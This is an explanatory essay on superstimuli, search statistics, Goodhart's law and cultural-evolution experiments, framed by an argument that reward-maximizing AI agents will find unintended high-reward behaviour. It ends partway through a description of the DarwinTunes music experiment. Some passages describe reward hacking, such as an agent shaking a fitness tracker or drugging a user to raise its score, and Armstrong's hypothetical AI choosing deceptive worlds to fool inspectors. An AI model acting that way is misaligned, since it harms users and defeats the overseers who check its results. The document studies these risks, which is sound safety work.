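# Who found modern superstimuli: cultural and market search, and what it suggests about AI agents maximizing reward

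## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

A superstimulus triggers an evolved response more strongly than anything the response evolved for. Candy bars are the usual example, since they are sweeter and fattier than any food a hunter-gatherer could find. People who work on AI are interested in superstimuli because many AI systems also learn from reward, and a system that searches hard enough for reward might find superstimuli of its own.

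The argument begins with a thought experiment by Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their makers intend). Someone trying to forecast 100,000 years ago how humans would end up spending their time would have thought it wildly improbable that they would eat ice cream, play video games, use social media or take fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. Yet all of these strongly trigger people's innate reward, and Byrnes adds that they do so systematically and by design.

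Byrnes put this forward in April 2025, in the comments under his post *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). The post responds to a book chapter by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and reward. Silver and Sutton expect a new generation of agents to learn mostly from their own experience. They propose to steer those agents with rewards built from measurable quantities. If a user asks for better fitness, for example, the agent's reward would depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. Byrnes agrees that such agents may be coming but thinks the plan for steering them will fail. One commenter agreed that things could go wrong but expected a different kind of failure, and Byrnes replied with the thought experiment.

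### Reward, value and the candy bar

A reward function is the rule that scores what happens to a learner. Animals are born with theirs, while programmers write an AI's. Part of the human reward function gives points for sweetness. The reward signal is the score at a particular moment, such as when a child has chocolate in her mouth. The value function is the learner's estimate, based on experience, of how much reward a situation or plan will bring. The child uses it when she walks past a shop and expects that buying chocolate there would be rewarding.

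A very simple rule for updating that estimate looks like this:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward received − old estimate)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If α is ½ and the child expects 2 points from her first candy bar but gets 10, her estimate rises to 6 after one bar, then to 8, then to 9. It keeps getting closer to the 10 points the reward function assigns.

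Candy is also out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the situations in which the reward function or the learner developed. It stops being out-of-distribution for the child's value function once she has eaten a few bars, but it remains so for her reward function, which evolved in a world without candy and won't evolve further during her lifetime.

Byrnes and the commenter were really arguing about this difference. The commenter expected goal misgeneralization, in which a learner pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the reward only in its earlier experience. For example, a toddler who has learned that red things are sweet might bite a red crayon. The crayon isn't rewarding, so the toddler's estimate drops and the problem mostly fixes itself. But when people try ice cream, the reward is high and their estimates go up. More experience won't reverse this, because ice cream does score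 highly on the reward function. When an AI similarly earns high reward in a way its designer did not want, it is usually called reward hacking or specification gaming.

Byrnes allows for cases where experience comes too late or never comes. If an agent edits its reward function, the change is hard to undo. An agent may also avoid the experience that would change its mind. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts. The drug would produce high reward, but they decide using their value function, which assigns it a low value. His argument is also about agents that keep learning as they act, as people do. Experience does not correct a system that stops learning after training.

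### Why nothing had tested the peaks

The study of superstimuli started with birds. In the 1950s, the biologist Niko Tinbergen made exaggerated dummies of eggs and beaks. Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known* (2017) reports that oystercatchers were willing to roll his huge eggs into their nests to incubate. Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* describes another early experiment, in which birds whose own eggs were lightly speckled tried to sit on enormous polka-dotted fakes and fell off.

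Selection corrects responses only to things that ancestors actually met. Many birds will choose a soccer ball over an egg. Macmillan's biology textbook *The fixed action pattern is a stereotyped behavior* explains that real eggs never reach that size, so selection has had no chance to shape a sensible response to egg-like objects that do. The same reasoning applies to sweetness. Suppose two reward functions assigned the same value to every food in the ancestral world and differed only on candy bars. Ancestors with either one would have eaten the same meals and left the same number of children, so selection could not have favored one over the other.

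That explains why the reward for candy went unchecked, but not why it is high rather than zero. The standard answer goes back to Staddon's *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (1975). As Bose, Windorfer and colleagues (2020) summarize it, such preferences can arise when an animal gains more by favoring slightly exaggerated things than it loses by choosing things that are too exaggerated. For a forager, sweeter fruit was usually better, and no fruit was dangerously sweet, so a preference for sweetness with no upper limit did no harm.

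Bose and colleagues ran their own experiment on a small African cichlid fish that lives in empty snail shells. They 3D-printed replica shells ranging in size from three standard deviations below the wild average to three above, and let each fish choose among seven. The favorite size averaged 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, close to the largest available, so the preference for large shells was still strong at the upper edge of what the lake contains. But the largest replicas were still plausible shells, so the experiment doesn't show how the fish would respond to a much larger one.

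There is also a more mechanical explanation, which does without costs and benefits. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, treat a stimulus as a list of numbers, one for how strongly it activates each receptor in a sense organ. The overlap of two stimuli is what you get by multiplying their numbers receptor by receptor and adding up:

a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

Now suppose an animal, through learning or evolution, responds strongly to one stimulus, s⁺, and weakly to another, s⁻. The model ranks its response to any new stimulus s by

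d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻

In an invented example, one receptor detects sweetness and another bitterness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Ripe fruit, the food to seek, is at (0.5, 0.1), and unripe fruit, the food to avoid, is at (0.2, 0.4). The score d(s) is then 0.12 for ripe fruit and −0.06 for unripe fruit. A candy bar at (0.9, 0) scores 0.27, higher than the ripe fruit the response was for. In general, d(s) keeps rising along the straight line from s⁻ through s⁺ and beyond, until the receptors reach their limits.

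The scores are only a ranking, so 0.27 does not mean a response twice as strong. But the shape of the prediction matches a good deal of laboratory data. In one experiment that Ghirlanda and Enquist cite, researchers rewarded some rats for responding to noise at 78 decibels but not at 87, and others for the reverse. In both groups, the response increased from the unrewarded side toward the rewarded side, regardless of which was louder. Herring gulls choosing between gray egg dummies consistently took the lighter one, but they did not reliably choose a pure white one, so even a simple preference for "more" can have a limit.

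Many exaggerations fail. The cichlids cared much less about a wide shell opening than about a large, intact shell. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* tested the prediction that the begging calls of cuckoo chicks would make barn swallows bring more food. The swallows did not bring more, and the males brought less. So a reward function can assign very high reward to some unfamiliar options, but not every departure from the familiar increases reward, and someone has to find the ones that do by trial and error.

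### Who does the trying

Tinbergen found the superstimuli for birds. In *Supernormal Stimuli*, the psychologist Deirdre Barrett (2010) points out that animals mostly encounter superstimuli when an experimenter builds them, whereas humans make their own, "from candy to pornography." This leaves open how humans do it, since few confectioners have known much about the brain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, had offered an answer three years earlier in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007). He describes the candy bar in machine learning terms, as "a point in tastespace that wasn't in the training dataset." Sweetness, salt and fat once went along with healthy food. A candy bar contains more of them, in more concentrated form, than anything in the ancestral environment, but they no longer indicate that the food is healthy. Because people cannot taste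 healthfulness, the market has no comparable incentive to restore that link.

In Yudkowsky's account, competition pushes products to that point. A manufacturer only has to make its product about 5% more tempting than the leading rival's, and then the rival has the same incentive. If every round added 5%, fifteen rounds would slightly more than double the temptation. Nothing stops this process at the edge of the ancestral range, because neither the seller nor the buyer has any way of noticing that edge. Yudkowsky thinks it also continues past the point where customers start getting hurt. He mentions at least three people who died after playing online games for days without rest.

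Yudkowsky argues that competition pushes game companies to make their games more addictive, even though players who lose their jobs cannot pay a subscription. He says a game 5% more addictive might take half of a competitor's customers, but he made up both figures to illustrate the point. In a comment on the essay, a reader raised the better objection that he had never bought World of Warcraft because he expected to get hooked. If enough customers think like him, the most addictive game loses sales. Markets reward what people buy, which can differ from what most strongly triggers their reward function.

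Still, unlike the bird experiments, the essay describes a search that runs without an experimenter like Tinbergen. Search here means any process that produces candidates, evaluates them and keeps the better ones, whether or not anyone intends the result. It is cumulative when it builds new candidates on earlier partial successes, as when a candy maker starts from last year's best seller.

### The argument in four premises

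Put together, the pieces make the following argument.

1. The human reward function has high peaks outside the range of things that human ancestors met.
2. Individuals rarely reach those peaks alone.
3. Populations reached them, by a large cumulative search through culture, technology and commerce.
4. Advanced AI agents will search harder, and will aim their search at their own reward.

The conclusion is that AI agents that maximize reward will find ways of earning it that seem as strange to their programmers as ice cream would have seemed to a forecaster 100,000 years ago.

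This follows only if the AI's reward function also has unchecked peaks. Byrnes gives examples from the fitness case. If "steps taken" means steps that a wearable tracker registers, the agent can take the tracker from its owner and attach it to a paint shaker. If the reward counts hours of sleep, the agent can drug the user. Programmers normally deal with such problems by training the agent, watching what it does and changing the reward function when they dislike the result. That works well for behavior they see, but they can't correct behavior that hasn't appeared yet, just as natural selection could do nothing about candy bars before they existed.

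Support for the four premises is uneven. Biological evidence supports the claim about peaks fairly well, at least in animals. Yudkowsky proposes a mechanism for the claim about populations in his essay, but he supports it with anecdotes more than measurements. The claim about AI agents is a forecast, and commenters on Byrnes's post disputed how far reward explains what goals a very capable agent would end up with.

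The two middle premises also go further than Byrnes did. He writes about what "humans" would wind up doing, as if humanity were one learner that had been at it for 100,000 years, and compares that learner to a single AI agent. His phrase about design suggests that somebody did the designing, but he doesn't say who. Naming the population as the finder changes what the example is evidence for. Nobody who enjoys ice cream today also bred the cows, refined the sugar and worked out the freezing. If it took millions of people and many generations to get there, then ice cream is evidence of what a very large search can do to a fixed reward function, and much weaker evidence of what one learner could do alone. To get a similar result, an AI agent would have to do that much searching itself or draw on searching done by others.

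A second difference is that in a market, the people who look for superstimuli are mostly not the people whose reward functions respond to them. A candy maker wants sales, and gets them by finding out what other people like to eat. The agent in premise 4 both searches for the reward and collects it. If the agent is after reward, this could make its search far more direct than a candy company's.

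## Why does more search find more extreme things?

According to the argument, ice cream and fentanyl are products of a very large search, and AI agents are likely to search even harder. How much that matters depends on how the results change as a search grows. Fairly simple arithmetic explains why a thousand times as many tries sometimes make almost no difference and sometimes make a very large one.

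### Measuring a search in bits

Suppose a cook makes 1,000 random desserts and keeps the tastiest. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) offers a way to measure what she has achieved. Take all the possible outcomes, find the share that are at least as good as the one she got, and count how many halvings it takes to get from the whole set down to that share:

bits = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

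The best of n random candidates is typically about a one-in-n result, so choosing it applies about log₂(n) bits of selection. That is about 10 bits for the best of 1,000 desserts, 20 for the best of a million and 30 for the best of a billion.

These bits measure how rare a result is within a pool of candidates, so the number of bits depends on the pool. Ice cream is extremely rare among random arrangements of molecules, but much less rare among the things a cook might make from cream, sugar and ice. *How to measure optimisation power* raises this problem by asking what "a million random tries" means. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay also complained, correctly, that the measure ignores how many trials a search used. A 20-bit result can come from a million blind tries or from a handful of well-chosen ones.

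### The shape of the tail

Ten more bits always means a rarer dessert. How much tastier it is depends on how tastiness is distributed across desserts, especially in the tail, where the extreme values are.

Suppose tastiness follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a compact formula for the best of n draws, measured in standard deviations above the average:

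expected best ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

This gives 3.2 for a thousand draws and 4.9 for a million. The formula is only meant for n up to 100 million, but another approximation, listed in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, gives about 6.1 for a billion. If the average dessert scores 100 points and the standard deviation is 15, the best of 1,000 scores about 149, the best of a million 173 and the best of a billion 191. Making a billion desserts instead of 1,000 is a million times as much work, but the best one scores less than 30% higher.

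In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are far more common. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−a), and a smaller a means a heavier tail. The best of n draws will be somewhere around the value that one draw in n exceeds, so

n × x^(−a) = 1, which gives x = n^(1/a)

With a = 2, a thousand times as many draws make the best one about 32 times as large, because the square root of 1,000 is about 32. The next thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 32 again.

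In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) models inventions as recipes and works out how the best draw grows for a range of distributions. Four of them compare as follows.

| Distribution | Best of a million, relative to best of 1,000 | Best of a billion, relative to best of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (distance above average) | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Exponential (each extra point cuts the odds by the same factor) | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |
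| Lognormal (the logarithm is normal, with a standard deviation of 1) | 5.1 times | 3.4 times |
| Pareto with a = 2 | 32 times | 32 times |

It is unclear which row best describes desserts, games or drugs. No row can hold at every level of reward, because receptors saturate and neurons can fire only so fast, which limits the reward signal. More search adds very little near that limit. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 1,000 tries already averages 0.999, and another billion tries can add only about 0.001.

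A rare result doesn't have to be strange, either. A one-in-a-billion dessert could just be a very good custard. A large search finds something strange only if the highest scores lie far from anything familiar, so the argument also depends on its claim about unchecked peaks.

Jones also proves that, for any continuous distribution, the chance that the next random draw beats the best of the previous K is about 1/K. Adding up these chances shows that a cook who makes a billion random desserts should expect to set only about 21 records, counting the first dessert. Companies that bring out a more tempting product every year must be doing something better than random sampling.

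### The chance of a rare find

Some targets are all-or-nothing. Suppose one random trial has probability p of hitting the target. The chance of missing every time in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, so

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each trial has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 1,000 trials give a 0.1% chance of at least one success, a million give 63%, and three million give 95%. For any large n, n trials with a one-in-n chance each give about a 63% chance of at least one success. *The power of selection* (2022) explains that the chance of missing every time, (1 − 1/n)^n, approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows.

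Someone who tried one new thing every day for fifty years would make about 18,000 trials and have a 1.8% chance of finding a one-in-a-million thing. In a population of a million such people, about 18,000 would find it, and everyone else could copy them. The formula assumes independent trials, but a million people who all cook from the same book make far fewer than a million separate trials.

### Building on partial successes

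The number of candidates a blind search must test grows very quickly as requirements are added. John Wentworth's *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* explains this with hiring. A test that half of all people pass supplies one bit of selection. If an employer requires k independent skills of this kind, only one person in 2^k has them all. Even testing everyone on Earth supplies only 33 or 34 bits. Training scales much better, because teaching someone ten skills takes about ten times as long as teaching one.

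Suppose a dessert recipe has ten steps, each with ten options, only one of which is right. There are 10^10 possible recipes, so a cook who guesses whole recipes at random needs about ten billion tries on average. If she can tell when a single step is right and keeps it, each step takes about ten guesses. The whole recipe then takes about 100, because the guesses for each step add up instead of multiplying. The right recipe is equally rare in both cases, at 33 bits.

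Choosing each part separately also helps when desserts vary in quality rather than being just right or wrong, as most real desserts do. *The power of selection* considers a normally distributed quality made up of k independent parts that matter equally. Picking the best of n versions of each part gets √k times as far above the average as picking the best of n complete versions. The best of ten draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so with ten parts and ten versions of each, the result is √10 × 1.54, or about 4.9 standard deviations. This takes 100 tests and gives a dessert as good as the best of a million whole desserts.

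This works only if partial successes are already rewarding. Sweet milk is pleasant, sweet cream is nicer, and cold sweet cream is nicer still, so a cook could reach ice cream through small improvements without knowing where they would lead. If the taste improves only when two steps are right at once, the ten-step recipe breaks into five pairs with 100 combinations each, and takes about 500 tries. If five steps have to be right together, it takes about 200,000. If nothing tastes better until all ten are right, the cook is back to ten billion tries.

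A search that follows partial successes can also get stuck at a good result and miss a better one. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared a searcher that climbs the nearest hill with one that finds the highest of many peaks. For example, a cook who accepts only improvements might arrive at an excellent custard that any single change would make worse. She would never reach ice cream from there, though a cook who started with a different recipe might.

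A cumulative search also has to keep what it finds. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* explains the biological case. If two parents have 16 offspring and only two survive to reproduce, selection supplies 3 bits per generation. Ten generations would supply 30 bits, as much as choosing the best of about a billion candidates. But copying errors keep adding harmful mutations, and at some point all of the selection goes into removing them, leaving none for further improvement. Similarly, a culture that forgets recipes as fast as it improves them makes no overall progress.

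Discoveries that survive can become ingredients for later ones. If a cook can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes. Thirty ingredients give about a billion recipes, and forty give about a trillion. In Jones's model, the number of ingredients grows exponentially and researchers evaluate every combination, so the best recipe improves exponentially too, even when the distribution of recipe quality has a tail as thin as a normal distribution's.

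Evaluating all the combinations is the hard part. When the economist Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, his colleague George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. Jones answers that people can throw out bad ideas without trying them, much as a chess grandmaster ignores most legal moves. If so, a knowledgeable searcher has covered more combinations than they have tried.

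### When a high score stops meaning what it did

So far, the cook has been able to recognize a good dessert by tasting it. In many searches, people judge candidates by a proxy for what they want. *Sampling with Costs* (Skufca and ben-Avraham, 2015) points out that in such cases the candidate that looks best may not be the best.

Problems of this kind are called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four types. The mildest is regressional Goodhart, in which the measure equals the goal plus random error, so whoever picks the highest score also picks a large error. If the goal and the error are both normal, independent and equally variable, the top scorer out of a million will be about 3.4 standard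 deviations above average on the goal. With a perfect measure, the top scorer would be 4.9 above. Searching more still helps, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign.

Heavy-tailed errors are much worse. Suppose the true value is normally distributed, the error follows the Pareto distribution with a = 2, and some candidate scores 1,000. An error that large happens about once in a million draws, while a true value even 10 standard deviations above the mean happens less than once in 10^23. So the score is almost certainly all error and gives almost no information about the true value. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result that as the required score rises, the average true value of the candidates that reach it falls back to the average of the whole pool. Their proof assumes that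 the error is independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption and construct a case in which large errors tend to come with low true values, so that harder selection drives the true value down to its minimum.

The candy bar is closest to a type of failure called extremal Goodhart, in which a measure works well over the range where people have checked it, but the search leaves that range. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The first is that the measure was always a simplification. Suppose a food's benefit is s − s²/20, where s is its sweetness, and no natural food is sweeter than 2. For natural foods, "benefit equals sweetness" is never off by more than about 10%. But at a sweetness of 20 the food is worthless, and at 30 it does serious harm. The second is that the relationship changes past some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low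 once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for, so its readings no longer predict the damage.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as especially worrying because a measure that works for ordinary options can fail abruptly, with little or no warning, when hard optimization selects options outside the range where it works.

However, it matters whose measure has failed. Someone who eats ice cream for pleasure gets what she wanted, and pleasure has failed only as natural selection's proxy for nourishment. Similarly, an agent that hacks its reward succeeds in finding high reward, but the reward fails to measure what the programmer intended.

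The rare-find formula also shows why a small search can miss such a failure completely. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study systems that generate N answers and return the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores are misleading only among the top share δ of answers. The most that this flaw can change the average quality of the chosen answer, as a fraction of the whole quality range, is

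1 − (1 − δ)^N

If the flaw affects one answer in a million, it can shift the average by at most 0.1% of the range when N is 1,000, and by at most 63% when N is a million. A developer who tests only the smaller search will see almost no sign of the problem. Such flaws may not be common, since Gui and colleagues found few in the real scoring systems they examined, all of them in code generation.

### Siren worlds

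Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes an extreme hypothetical case, in which a malicious AI designs possible future worlds and shows them to people, who choose which one to bring about. The AI has to answer honestly and can do harm only by choosing which worlds to show. People inspect each world with whatever tests they can think of, but a whole world is far more complicated than any set of tests. So the AI can look for a siren world, one that seems irresistible but contains terrible suffering that the tests don't detect.

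Armstrong then removes the AI from the scenario. The siren world was already among the possible worlds, so people who searched through all of them for the most attractive one could find it even if nobody had planted it.

Good worlds may greatly outnumber siren worlds, because a siren world needs both the suffering and the machinery to hide it. Armstrong takes this argument seriously, but he thinks what he calls marketing worlds are a more common danger. These worlds happen to be extremely good at passing inspection and may be terrible otherwise, though they don't hide anything on purpose. A marketing world can easily outscore a truly good world, because people in the good world spend their effort on things other than impressing an inspector.

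A bigger search can make things worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one dessert in 1,000 is excellent and scores 90. One in a million is bad for people but fools the taster into giving it 100, and everything else scores below 90. A cook who tries 1,000 desserts has a 63% chance of finding an excellent one and a 0.1% chance of being fooled. With 10,000 tries, she almost certainly finds an excellent one, and her chance of being fooled is still only 1%. With a million tries, her chance of being fooled rises to 63%.

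The numbers depend on the bad dessert scoring higher than the excellent one. If both scored 90, a larger search would do no harm, because the excellent desserts would still outnumber the bad ones a thousand to one.

Armstrong's main remedy is to search less hard. If the cook takes the first dessert that scores at least 90, she ends up with a bad one only about once in 1,000 times, however many desserts there are. He also suggests limiting the pool. Twenty-five important yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million possible worlds, which he thinks are probably too few to include a marketing world. But none of the decisions may involve switching on an AI that is trying to win the inspectors' approval, because even a small search could then turn up a world designed to impress them.

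A commenter objected that nobody has the computing power to search through possible universes. That is a fair point about universes, but people search through recipes, games and advertisements all the time. The difficulty with applying Armstrong's remedy to these searches is getting people to stop searching. If Yudkowsky is right about markets, a candy maker who settles for a good enough recipe will lose customers to a rival who keeps looking for a better one.

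## Could individuals have found these things without culture?

A cook who made a billion desserts would find some remarkable ones, but no one lives long enough to make that many. The search requires producing candidates, judging them, and keeping the good ones so that the next cook can start from there. People judge the candidates with their own reward functions. Premises 2 and 3 depend on how much of the producing and keeping one person can do, and how much more a population does.

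An animal can recognize a reward that it could not have produced. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let each rat give itself a small current by pressing a lever. With the electrode in certain places, the rats pressed the lever again and again. They needed no culture to notice that kind of reward or to learn how to get more of it. But no rat could have made the electrode, so although their brains could respond this strongly all along, the response appeared only when people supplied the equipment.

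People are much better than rats at making things, so a lone person should get further. But evidence is hard to find, because almost nobody grows up without culture.

### What people found before factories

Some strong rewards occur naturally. Bees make honey and fruit ferments by itself, so a hungry person can find both by tasting what is around. Honey is about 80% sugar, a larger share than in most chocolate bars, so foragers who raided hives already had something very sweet. This is a problem for the usual explanation that people overeat candy because it is sweeter than anything in the past. Foragers did lack a food that combined that much sugar with a lot of fat and that they could get at any hour without risking stings. Some of the overeating may also come from the way the body controls appetite.

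Drugs and alcohol followed a similar path. People in the Andes have chewed coca leaves for thousands of years, but the leaves contain only about 1% cocaine or less. Yeast generally stops fermenting at around 15% alcohol, so beer and wine stay weak without distillation. Small-scale societies found many of the things that modern products concentrate, but did not concentrate them, which takes chemistry and equipment.

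Even these older discoveries are weak evidence of what individuals could find alone, since people mostly learned them from each other. Coca chewers, for example, learn from other chewers to add lime or plant ash, which helps release the drug.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks people who have to start from nothing find very little. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* retells his stories of European explorers stranded in unfamiliar places. They were mostly fit young men, often chosen for their education, and they usually starved, some of them in Arctic lands that the Inuit considered among their richest hunting grounds. Local know-how was too complicated to work out on the spot. In Tierra del Fuego, making an arrow took 14 steps, seven tools and six materials, starting with a gnarled wood that nobody would choose without already knowing it was good.

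The explorers are weaker evidence against individual discovery than they seem. They had months rather than decades, and a starving person can't survive many failed experiments. Their deaths show that a clever person can't quickly rebuild what a society built over generations, but they leave open what a well-fed person could discover in a lifetime.

Pleasure should also be easier to search for than survival, because people can judge it much faster. In Henrich's example, the ancient Mexicans soaked their corn in a solution of burnt seashells, which prevents a vitamin deficiency. Europeans and Americans skipped the soaking for about four hundred years. Three million Americans fell ill, and up to a hundred thousand died, before scientists worked out the cause in 1937. People who eat untreated corn get no immediate sign that anything is wrong, whereas they can tell within seconds that ice cream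 is good. If culture could find the treatment for corn with such slow and confusing feedback, it is much less surprising that it found ice cream.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Laboratory experiments let researchers watch a chain of people improve something from the start. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the best-known one in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). Maxime Derex and colleagues first ran it in Lille and published it in 2019. Participants try to make a wheel roll faster down a one-meter track by moving the weights on its four spokes. Each spoke has one weight, which can sit in any of 12 positions, so there are 20,736 possible settings.

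In Lille, the participants worked in chains of five. Each had five tries and then passed their last two settings and the resulting speeds to the next person. Their pay depended partly on how well that person did. Across 14 chains, the average speed on a participant's last try rose from 123.6 meters per hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel reaches about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first person's average and the maximum.

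People later in the chains didn't understand the wheel any better than those before them. After their five tries, participants guessed which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first people in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last averaged 4.5.

In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory. This did not make the wheels improve faster, and most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the center of mass lies. Only six of the 56 people who inherited a theory got one that covered both factors. People who inherited a theory about one factor learned more about that factor and less about the other, probably because they stopped trying settings that would have taught them about the other.

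Högberg and colleagues ran 90 more people through versions of the task in Gothenburg and saw the same general improvement, but they interpret it differently. The experiment records what people do with the weights, and Högberg and colleagues think this is little evidence of what people are thinking. They also point to a rival version from Lyon, whose researchers attributed much of the improvement to technical reasoning, the ability to think about how physical objects behave.

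A cleaner test is to make reasoning useless and see whether the chains still improve. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, did this in two experiments with 450 people each. Some chains worked with a digital wheel. Others saw only four sliders, with the same payoffs as the corresponding wheel. In the remaining chains, the researchers shuffled the payoffs at random among the settings, so there was no pattern to discover and people could only try settings and keep the good ones. Payoffs in these shuffled chains still rose by about 1.3 pence per generation in the first experiment.

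Having a pattern to work with helped. People whose sliders followed the physics of the wheel earned about 11 pence more than people with shuffled sliders. Some of that lead was luck, because beginners tend to set all the sliders to the same position, and on the wheel those balanced settings paid 22.6 pence on average, against 8.4 for the rest. In a redesigned task where balanced settings no longer had this advantage, the lead shrank to about 4 pence. Seeing the wheel roll did not measurably improve either result.

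The Lille experiment lacks an important comparison for premise 2. Every participant belonged to a chain, so nobody knows how one person with 25 tries would have done. One person could also keep partial successes by writing down the best settings. The experiment is good evidence that improvement doesn't require understanding, but much weaker evidence that it requires more than one person.

Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, come closer to the missing comparison. They had people, and in some cases learning bots, build virtual objects. Groups made more complex objects than isolated individuals did in the same time. The groups had more total working time, but real populations have the same advantage, since their members live and experiment in parallel. They also found that individual reasoning plays an important role in producing the innovations, so the groups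 weren't just combining parts at random.

### Does a larger population find more?

Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna call a population whose members learn from each other a collective brain. They argued in 2016 that inventions come mostly from lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. A society should then innovate faster if more people are in contact, if they copy each other accurately, and if they differ enough to have something to exchange.

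Henrich had proposed a mathematical model of the effect of numbers in 2004. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, explain how it works before attacking it. Everyone in the new generation copies the most skilled person in the old one. Most copies come out worse than the original, but a few come out better, and a larger population produces more of the lucky ones. Suppose the typical copy falls short by α, and β measures how much the copies vary. If the copies follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, then the best person's skill changes each generation by about

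β × (ln N + 0.58) − α

where N is the number of learners. With invented values of α = 7 and β = 1, skill holds steady at around 620 learners. A population of 100 loses 1.8 points per generation, and a population of 10,000 gains 2.8. The logarithm grows slowly, as it did for the best of n desserts, but here the gain or loss comes again every generation. Harder skills need more people. If α rises from 7 to 8, the break-even population grows to nearly 1,700.

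Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmania seemed to have lost technologies after rising seas cut it off from the Australian mainland. Some evidence from elsewhere supports the idea. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd reported in 2010 that, among ten island societies in Oceania, those with larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Other researchers found the same relationship in 45 food-producing societies around the world, but not in a similar sample of 34 hunter-gatherer groups.

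Vaesen and colleagues think the model fails even in theory. Its result depends on everyone copying the most skilled person. If learners copy the most common behavior instead, or copy only a parent, population size stops affecting skill. If they copy at random, it matters only within a certain range. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children mostly learn from their parents and only later, if at all, from others. Vaesen and colleagues also object that the model defines complex skills as those that are hard to copy, while other researchers define complexity differently and get different results. And a group that has lost its best net-maker can practice more, trade with its neighbors or accept catching fewer fish instead of giving up nets.

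These objections are strong for ancient Tasmania but weaker for ice cream. A confectioner doesn't have to learn from his father, and he has good reason to copy the best-selling product in town. Written recipes also make copying far more accurate than it is in Henrich's model. So a modern market may fit Henrich's assumptions better than the societies he was trying to explain.

Experiments on group size have not settled the dispute. In 2013 Derex and other colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players watched demonstrations of how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net, then tried for themselves. The net was harder to make but could earn more. After each try, players could see the other group members' scores and study one member's method. Nature summarized this experiment and another published around the same time as showing that larger groups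 are better at maintaining and improving cultural knowledge. But Andersson and Read (2014) reanalyzed the game's data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that the larger groups did worse.

Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, gave people half-finished puzzles from the previous "generation." The number of pieces solved rose over time when participants saw three of these puzzles at once, but not when they saw only one. This fits the idea that groups gain by combining partial successes, since each person may have solved a different part of the puzzle. But in other experiments, having more people or more examples to learn from did not increase the complexity of folk tales or the flight distance of paper planes.

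A large group is probably not enough if everybody copies the same thing. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews experiments in which groups accumulated more when they were larger or only partly connected, and when people could teach or talk to each other. A fully connected group may drop every approach except the early favorite, and connecting people only partly can keep several approaches going.

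### Seven thousand listeners

The argument about superstimuli concerns things that people judge by how much they enjoy them, whereas wheels and fishing nets have an objective score. The DarwinTunes experiment is much closer to what the argument describes. *Evolution of music by public choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) tested whether listeners could turn noise into music through their choices alone, without a composer.

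They started with eight-second loops of computer-generated sound, each with four bars of four beats. Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012) adds that the loops used the Western twelve-tone scale so that listeners would not find them too alien. The researchers avoided realistic instruments because someone who disliked an instrument, such as the accordion, might vote against a good tune. A program first bred a varied population of 100 loops from two random ancestors, without human input.

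Visitors to a website then heard loops in random order and rated them from 1 ("I can't stand it") to 5 ("I love it"), without seeing anyone else's ratings. According to New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct*, each time 20 loops had ratings, the program discarded the bottom ten and paired up the top ten. Each pair had four offspring, which mixed the parents' code and had a few random mutations, and these 20 offspring replaced the 20 rated loops. Over 2,513 generations, 6,931 listeners gave 85,533 ratings to 50,480 loops.

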